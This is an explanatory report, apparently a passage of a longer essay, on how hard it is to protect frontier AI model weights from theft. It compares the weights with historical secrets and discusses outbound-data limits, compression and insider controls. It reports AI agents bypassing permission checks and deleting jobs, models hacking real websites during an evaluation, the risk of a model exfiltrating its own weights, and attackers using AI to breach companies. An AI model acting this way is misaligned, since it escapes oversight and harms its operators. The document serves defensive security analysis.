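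The famous cases are also a tiny and unusual share of all secrets. Galison reports that the United States made about 33 million classification decisions in 2001, and estimates that the body of classified material is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. Most of those secrets were probably dull, and no foreign state may ever have wanted them. The famous cases are the ones that mattered, eventually became public and made good stories.

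In 1970, the Pentagon asked its scientific advisers how long secrets last. A Defense Science Board (1970) task force, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised against counting on vital information to stay secret for more than one year, and added that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret.

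The task force could cite the Soviet Union, which had quickly learned about the atomic bomb, and Britain and China, which soon built hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. But when it reported that July, Britain had not yet admitted reading Enigma, and Corona satellites were still flying under a vague official description. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG the same year. Even members who knew about such secrets could not have cited them openly, so the public examples were mostly secrets that had already failed.

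The five-year guess was still reasonable for some discoveries. Outsiders published GCHQ's ideas about two to six years after GCHQ found them. The Defense Science Board was counting independent discovery as well as theft, and it advised leaving most research open and concentrating secrecy on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. Similarly, some of the theory behind the stealth programme was public, while the construction methods stayed secret.

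Vermeer (2024) faces a similar difficulty in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, which compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The study covers how governments and companies control technologies, not how well they keep secrets. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, but also because they differ from one another. Vermeer concludes that none is a perfect match for AI.

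The nuclear example shows how easily people draw the wrong lesson from a single case. After 1945, some American policymakers expected the US monopoly on nuclear weapons to last indefinitely, and the Soviet test of 1949 proved them wrong. By the 1960s, many expected the weapons to spread quickly, and President Kennedy suggested that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten countries have ever acquired them, although dozens could have.

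## Why model weights are harder to keep than these secrets

Britain had at least six of those eight conditions when it hid from Germany that it had broken Enigma. The weights of an AI model sold to the public lack five of them. Rival states know what to look for, and the owner cannot count on them to trust a broken system the way Germany trusted Enigma. No cover story can hide a product that has customers. The weights are on networked machines, and a state that copied them could probably use them soon afterwards. Some of these disadvantages are inherent to weights, but others come from business decisions that a company or a government could reverse at a cost.

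### Security levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully met SL3, and that SL3 was well below what was needed to keep out China. Reuters could not verify the report.

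Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the rating was too low, because an assessor without such access may miss weaknesses as well as defences.

Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the ratings. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes security measures designed to protect weights against non-state attackers. Its risk report of August 2026 kept the same scope, although its models had become much more capable. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the protections cover attacks by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer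 could stop such attackers.

RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, so a company that leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope does not fully meet that level, unless RAND meant only less skilled ones. This gives Rosen's judgement some support that does not depend on the disputed assessments.

Anthropic has serious defences. The August report lists ten, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outbound data, a restriction that lets only approved programs run, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. John Walker would have found it harder to copy the US Navy's keys if each visit to the safe had needed a second person's approval. But the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

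### A target that everyone knows about

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that Los Alamos appeared on no map while scientists there designed the atomic bomb, and that families arrived under code names. AI companies work in public, because their data centres take up too much land and electricity to hide and journalists report where the most important teams sit. For example, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter.

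Outsiders even know about some models that no customer can use. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, which the company intended only for internal work. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model with outside users. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was grateful for the disclosure but thought it would be extremely bad if anyone stole Model 2.

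A company could stop disclosing its internal models, but the public would then know less about the risks those models pose. Rival states might still infer that the company has valuable models by watching its spending, hiring and products. A leading AI company can therefore choose whether to disclose any single model, but it can't plausibly hide that it has weights worth stealing.

### What a thief would still need

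Unlike a stealth aircraft, a stolen model doesn't have to be manufactured. AI Frontiers points out that copying the weights file is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access to it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. To use it, the thief needs chips, software and people who know how to run a large model.

The number of chips is the easiest part to estimate. A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, and the whole file has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least

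2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips.

Four servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some memory for its calculations. If the thief stored each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, the file would shrink to 500 gigabytes and fit on a single server, though the model's answers might get worse. Any major state can obtain this much hardware. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on research problems, would take far more hardware.

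A lack of software or skill is unlikely to delay a Chinese thief for long. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 has about a trillion weights, which anyone can download and run with free software. A stolen American model might have an unusual architecture or depend on programs written for its owner's chips, so engineers would have to work out the differences. Other forms of spying might help them. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. The time needed would vary with the model, but weeks or months seems a better guess than years.

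The owner also cannot make a stolen copy useless. Germany could have changed Enigma's wheels, and the US Navy issued new keys every month, but nothing a company does to its own weights affects a copy in another country. The company can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to lose value. Changing how it does business would not solve this problem or make a copy harder to use.

### Copies on connected machines

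The owners of the F-35 kept their most sensitive data offline. A company that sells access to a model cannot do the same with its weights, because they have to be in the memory of machines that process customers' requests, which arrive over the internet.

Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody knew how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker could not extract the weights through the connection. He said engineers had learned over decades of trial and error that a system can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, but they had no such experience with weights.

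A key is also far smaller than a model's weights. A sealed chip can store and use a key without ever releasing it, whereas a large model has to be spread over dozens of chips that constantly exchange data. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, according to AI Frontiers.

Each additional data centre gives attackers another target. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other routes to its models' abilities. Better defences against distillation, for example, make theft more attractive by comparison.

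The weights have to be in working memory whenever the model runs, but the company decides how many sites hold them and whether the public can send requests to those sites.

### Staff without clearances

Most researchers who build AI models have no security clearance, and many could not easily get one. A standard American background check can take months or years, and investigators may want to interview an applicant's friends and relatives. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China. This doesn't establish their citizenship or loyalty, but it suggests that many background checks would require inquiries abroad.

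Foreign birth would have been a poor way to identify the spies in the earlier cases. Walker, Pelton and Kampiles were Americans with clearances, and Cairncross was a British civil servant. A company that excluded foreign researchers would still be exposed to employees who needed money.

Companies have started to act on the danger. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2026, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. Anthropic said in a filing before it listed its shares that people using false identities had already applied for jobs and that it expected more to apply. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

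These problems are easier to reverse than they look, because the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Nevo says that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of the leading model. The analyst Dean Ball warned that top engineers would join a start-up before they agreed to live in rural North Dakota, but on Nevo's account most of them would not have to move there.

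### Income and speed

Rosen recommends that companies isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. All three could slow the development of new models. Arnold stresses that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months, so a company that waited for secure infrastructure would fall far behind one that did not.

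Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the dangers of its models, was one attempt to resist this pressure. thezvi describes the original idea as deciding in advance which precautions to take if a model reached a given level of danger. Companies in a hurry to release a model can find reasons to change such rules, and thezvi expects them to do so when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, both open with recommendations for the whole industry and include an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

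In the online debate about the third version, participants disagreed about whether any company could withstand state-backed hackers. One pointed out that the US government had used Claude to process classified information, and argued that a server safe enough for secret documents should be safe enough for the weights. Another replied that the government's copy was probably reasonably secure, but that the same weights were also in ordinary data centres connected to the internet, and removing them would mean closing the consumer business and losing 99 per cent of the company's income. A third doubted that even classified networks were safe enough, since states regularly steal from them.

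The reply about other data centres is persuasive because a thief needs only the least protected copy. The 99 per cent figure was a guess, and it applies only to models on sale. Anthropic does not sell Model 2, so it could move that model to isolated machines without losing customers, but according to thezvi, the company protected it only to the ASL-3 standard.

Income therefore cannot explain why a company leaves its best internal model exposed to state espionage, but the pressure to move quickly might. In the same debate, someone suggested that a company could do its most advanced AI research on protected servers. The reply was that building them would halt progress in training for months, if not years. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for that estimate, but if it is roughly right, a company with close competitors will not accept the delay unless they do too. Anne Neuberger, a former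 deputy national security adviser, thinks that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it.

### Attackers who use AI

RAND defines its levels partly by the number of skilled people behind an attack, and AI can now do much of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. It had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. States used to have a large advantage in finding unknown flaws, which Anthropic's August report put out of scope.

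If AI let each professional do the work of ten, the ten-person team that SL3 is meant to stop could do as much work as the 100-person operation that SL4 is meant to stop. A company at SL3 might then no longer keep out a criminal syndicate, even though the company's defences had not weakened. This overstates the change somewhat, because extra labour does not give criminals a state's legal cover or its ability to intercept communications.

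AI companies are already targets of such attacks. A Russian-speaking criminal described in the same report used AI to attack about thirty of them in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole access keys from one AI vendor and tried more than a dozen routes to the model without reaching it. This is Anthropic's account of its own defences, and the attacker wanted to use the model, not necessarily to copy its weights. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into a company's systems is still a long way from copying its weights, but three people are far fewer than the hundred or thousand in RAND's upper classes.

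OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations had warned about AI-driven attacks in an open letter that August (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Anthropic restricts what its own models will do for hackers, but no company can restrict other developers' models, especially those with downloadable weights, so no single owner can reverse this disadvantage.

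AI agents are also a new kind of insider. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted many computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Copying a file would not have caused that kind of disruption. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but it still does not monitor every employee's AI use.

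Unlike a blueprint, a model with access to its own weights might try to copy them elsewhere. Anthropic assesses this danger and argues that it would probably notice an attempt, but Mowshowitz is not convinced. In one Anthropic evaluation, AI models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which was discovered only in a later review. Keeping agents away from the weights would reduce the danger but sacrifice some of the speed that agents provide.

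### Can a file in constant use stay secret for two years?

The most pessimistic argument concerns future defences as well as present ones. In an online discussion of how to prepare for AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, one participant proposed that an attempt to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, even if it were among China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year. Another participant, who used to work in formal security, thought it unreasonable to expect this for a file in use.

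The goal is demanding. If the chance of theft is the same every month, an 80 per cent chance of surviving 24 months requires a monthly chance m such that

(1 − m)²⁴ = 0.8,

which makes m about 0.9 per cent. If ten equally protected data centres hold the weights, and thefts from them are independent, the monthly chance at each has to be below about 1 in 1,000. Competition makes the problem worse. If three companies have models of similar strength and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. A state that would be satisfied with any of the three can concentrate on the weakest.

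The pessimist thought that RAND's measures would not achieve the goal and did not cover many standard spying techniques. A company can also enforce its security policy perfectly and still lose the weights to an attack the policy didn't anticipate. But the pessimist's main objection was that no company would accept the isolation and the control over suppliers that RAND describes. The pessimist had often told clients that only one measure would give the assurance they wanted. The clients usually refused it, adopted something much weaker and treated the two as equivalent.

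The historical evidence for the technical claim is mixed. The US Navy's keys were in use on ships all over the world, and Walker sold them for years. But engineers at Lockheed and Northrop worked with stealth designs every day, and the Soviet Union apparently did not get them. So a secret in daily use can still be kept, although neither company had to let the public send requests to the machines that held its drawings. The pessimist argued from experience and judgement, and did not show that the goal was impossible.

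The claim about institutions is easier to believe. It fits the low ratings of December 2026 and Anthropic's decision to leave state attackers out of scope, even for a model it does not sell. The pessimist concluded that adequate security would practically shut a company down and let a competitor without it take the lead. Preparing for the consequences of a theft might be better, but the pessimist doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences were likely to fail.

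That conclusion depends on competitors being able to ignore the same rules. A legal requirement like the one Neuberger wants would bind all American companies, and so produce the shared slowdown that Aschenbrenner proposed. Foreign developers could still catch up during the delay, but they would have to do so without stolen American weights.

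## Why model weights may be easier to keep than these secrets

Walker handled the key lists that he photocopied for Moscow, and Pelton remembered where the cable tap was. Their jobs required them to read or know the secret. Nobody has to read model weights to do a job, and nobody could remember them. At one number per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to write down a trillion weights. (Brundage says hundreds of thousands of years, which would fit a model about ten times larger.)

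Brundage bases his case for optimism on the size of the weights file and on how few people need the file itself. Customers and most of a company's own researchers only send the model questions and receive answers, so a company could let many people use a model while almost nobody could copy it. Lockheed could not restrict its drawings this way, because its engineers needed to see them to build an aircraft. Brundage admits that such protection would be hard to build, but he had not seen an argument that it was impossible.

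RAND describes three ways for staff to work on weights they cannot copy:

- They use only functions that the security team has checked. The checks have to be strict, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless until a program calls it a trillion times.
- They run any code they like, on a machine that can send out very little data.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where guards stop anyone from bringing in or taking out a storage device.

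Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work requires full access to the weights, so companies would have to rewrite it or confine it to the isolated room. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Ideas fit in a sentence

Brundage is much less hopeful about AI methods, which a researcher can pass on in a sentence or two. He suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise find that methods have no natural "size defense". Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

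This difference affects how burdensome protection is. From SL2 upwards, RAND would keep weights off laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. A company can hardly do the same with methods, which are in its code, documents, messages and conversations. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would protect the most sensitive methods by banning remote work on them, restricting travel and providing living quarters on site. Protecting weights at the same level also requires strict rules, but they apply mainly to machines and the few people who work near them.

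A stolen method may still be worth more than stolen weights in the long run, because the thief can use it in every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a two-year lead in methods needs only an eighth of the computing. Brundage replies that the thief also needs computers, which governments can control more easily than ideas. That argument is good when the thief is short of chips, but weaker when the thief is a state with large data centres.

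### What a limit on outbound data can do

A company can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes over its network. This holds even if the thief controls every computer inside, so the defender does not have to find every software flaw before a state does. But the thief must not be able to change the limit. RAND would build it into the hardware at SL4, for example with cables of limited capacity.

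At 1 gigabyte a day, copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take

2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years.

But a thief may not need the whole file, because a model often works reasonably well with half a byte per weight. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time a theft takes from months to days. Its full tests covered only models with at most 7 billion weights, so the 100-fold figure is less certain for the largest models.

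RAND suggests a much tighter limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, for a machine on which staff run their own code. The table compares the two limits:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 2,000 GB | 5.5 years | 570 years |
| Half a byte per weight | 500 GB | 1.4 years | 143 years |
| Weights shrunk 16 times | 125 GB | 4 months | 36 years |
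| Weights shrunk 100 times | 20 GB | 20 days | 5.7 years |

A limit on outgoing data that looks safe for the full file can be too loose for a compressed copy, but a tight enough limit works even under the most pessimistic estimate of compression. RAND anticipated part of this problem in 2024, when it advised companies to assume that the useful size of the weights was at least ten times smaller than the file. Some of the limits it gave as examples now look too loose. At SL4, it suggested letting out no more than 5 per cent of the file's size each year, but a thief who shrank the weights 100 times could take out the whole compressed copy in about ten weeks. It also suggested that up to 50 researchers might each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month. That adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, so an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy the half-byte version in ten months.

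RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right depends partly on who uses the model.

### Internal models and public ones

A service that sent a billion people 4 kilobytes of text each per day would emit 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights. A limit on total output low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also make the service unworkable. Such a limit therefore protects a model that a company keeps for its own research far better than one it sells to the public.

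One way to narrow this gap is to compress the answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes running a weaker model both inside and outside the protected data centre. The data centre then sends out only the information that the outside copy needs to reproduce the strong model's answer. Where the weaker model would have chosen the same word, almost nothing has to be sent.

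In a small experiment, this approach needed less than one bit per token, and the post's hoped-for figure was a tenth of a bit. Four kilobytes of English is roughly 1,000 tokens, so at one bit per token the imagined service would emit 125 gigabytes a day, enough to carry the full weights in 16 days. At a tenth of a bit it would take 160 days. Despite this large improvement, a total limit alone would still not protect the weights of a trillion-parameter model with so many users.

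The post reached a more hopeful result by assuming a model about 50 times larger and an output of one short book per person over the model's lifetime. The service's total output would then be about a tenth of the size of the weights. That calculation uses the hoped-for tenth of a bit, and at one bit the output would be about as large as the weights. The author, who was not a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that the approach could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

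*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model would write the text and send questions to the strong model, which could return only a few bits. At ten bits per request, a billion requests a day would release 1.25 gigabytes, close to the daily limit in the first calculation. But the quality of the answers would depend partly on the weaker model.

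A thief could not fill all of a service's traffic with stolen data, because customers would notice if their answers turned into nonsense. The thief would have to hide a little data in each answer. In the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter estimated how long this would take for a 0.64-terabyte model. If each conversation leaked 128 bytes, it would take about 46 years at 10 million conversations a month, but only five and a half months at a billion a month. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that, in addition to the total limit, companies check that every outgoing message matches an incoming request and verify who their customers are. These checks make hidden leaks harder, but they cannot give the simple guarantee that a low total limit gives.

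The public service may matter less for the models that states most want. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate AI research, more of a leading model's value will come from use inside the company than from customers. The company would then give up less income by keeping the model internal. Much of the internal output could also stay on the protected site, including rejected drafts, intermediate reasoning and experiments that run on neighbouring machines.

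### Which defences are ready

Companies already use some of these measures, though not yet at a level meant to stop a state. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data, which it called preliminary. It expected to lower them over time to the point where even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed.

Requiring several people to approve a copy can be very effective against a lone insider. The NSA adopted a similar rule for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers. If one employee in a thousand were a spy, and the two approvers were chosen independently, the chance that both were spies would be

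0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million.

A rule requiring a second person's approval can fail if the two people are working together. Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend, so a company should not let employees choose their own second approver. The rule also fails if an intruder can take over both accounts or bypass the software that requires approval.

Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage, but encryption during use is less advanced. A chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting data only in a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved programs. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found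 gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the makers of commercial AI chips did not promise that their chips would withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into chips, so a company that wants them by 2029 has to press its suppliers now.

Isolated sites use older technology, but companies would have to build them and learn to work in them. In the isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose, most research would take place away from the machines that hold the weights. A physical limit on how much data could leave those machines would hold even if every other defence failed. The researchers want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the buildings and hardware would have to exist already. The researchers are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough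 without government help, and whether any long-distance link between sites would be safe from a state.

Some of this work may now be delaying new models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was willing to lose some time for security, though six weeks is far too short to build an isolated site.

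### Nuclear weapons and root keys

Brundage compares model weights with two things that their owners have kept safe, one of which is nuclear weapons. Nobody has destroyed an American city with a stolen nuclear weapon, although some people would like to. The weapons must be ready for use at short notice to deter anyone, so their owners have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years keeping them both secure and available. Brundage argues that, as a result, a country that wants nuclear weapons does better to build one than to steal one, and he wants to make the same true of AI models.

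The atomic bomb shows the main weakness in this comparison. The Soviet Union stole the design of the American bomb but is not known to have stolen a bomb. A bomb is heavy and bulky, and its owner will notice if it disappears. Weights are information, like the design, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A bomb also stays in storage, while a commercial model answers questions all day. The comparison works better for weights behind a tight limit on outbound data, because the limit makes the file, like a bomb, hard to move.

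Brundage also compares model weights to the root keys that protect internet traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a digital certificate that vouches for the bank's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which can be trusted only if the companies' root keys stay secret. A thief with a root key could impersonate almost any website. These keys would be worth billions to criminals, and billions of people rely on them, yet certificate authorities routinely keep them safe.

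Sealed devices let people use a cryptographic key without reading it, and RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models. Their larger size also makes weights harder to steal than keys. A 4,096-bit key is only 512 bytes, so sending it out under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would take about five seconds.

But engineers have much more experience protecting keys in use than protecting weights in use. Certificate authorities also use their root keys rarely, keeping them offline and signing everyday certificates with lesser keys, whereas a public model's weights are in constant use. If someone steals a root key, browser makers can stop trusting it, but nobody can disable stolen weights.

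An intruder can sometimes do harm with a key without removing it from its device. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Someone who broke into an AI company could similarly leave the weights in place and run the model without supervision. Redwood Research considers this less bad than stealing the weights, because the intruder has to stay in the company's data centre and the company may eventually notice.

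### How long the weights have to stay secret

Stolen weights lose most of their commercial value once anyone can download an equally good model. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Other estimates vary with the ability and the test:

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
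|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The October figure, from Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, is a general estimate based on an index that combines many tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the gap in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

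Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

A short lag makes imperfect security more useful. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model's weights each month. The chance of keeping them for three months is

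0.95³ ≈ 86 per cent.

The chance of keeping the weights secret is about 70 per cent over seven months, but only 29 per cent over two years. Defences that would probably fail over two years could therefore protect a model for most of its commercial life.

This holds only for a single model. A thief who stays inside the company's systems can take the next model too, just as Walker could copy next month's keys. The lag starts at a model's public release, so a company that first uses a model internally for six months would have to protect it for about nine months.

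Better security may also lengthen the lag. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. If those methods keep working, open models may improve more slowly, and a closed model's stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. The methods also weaken the objection that guarding weights is pointless when rivals can copy the outputs.

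Model weights may have to stay secret much longer to prevent harm than to protect a commercial lead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model a few months behind the leaders, refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. A thief could also remove a stolen model's safeguards, and its owner could not restore them.

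Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws the opposite conclusion from the progress of open models, arguing that if anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos no longer keeps that ability from criminals. The argument is strong for abilities that open models already have but weaker for those they lack, since even a lag of four to seven months gives software companies time to use the stronger model to find and repair flaws in their software.

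How long weights must stay secret therefore depends on the danger they pose. Stolen weights stop adding to that danger once an open model can do the same harm or defences have caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to replace their own vulnerable encryption within about seven months of announcing the weaknesses, which is about as long as open models take to catch up in cybersecurity. Some other owners of vulnerable encryption will need longer. Nobody can say when vaccines and other defences against biological weapons will be ready, so the owner of a model that could help someone make such a weapon would have to plan to protect its weights for years.
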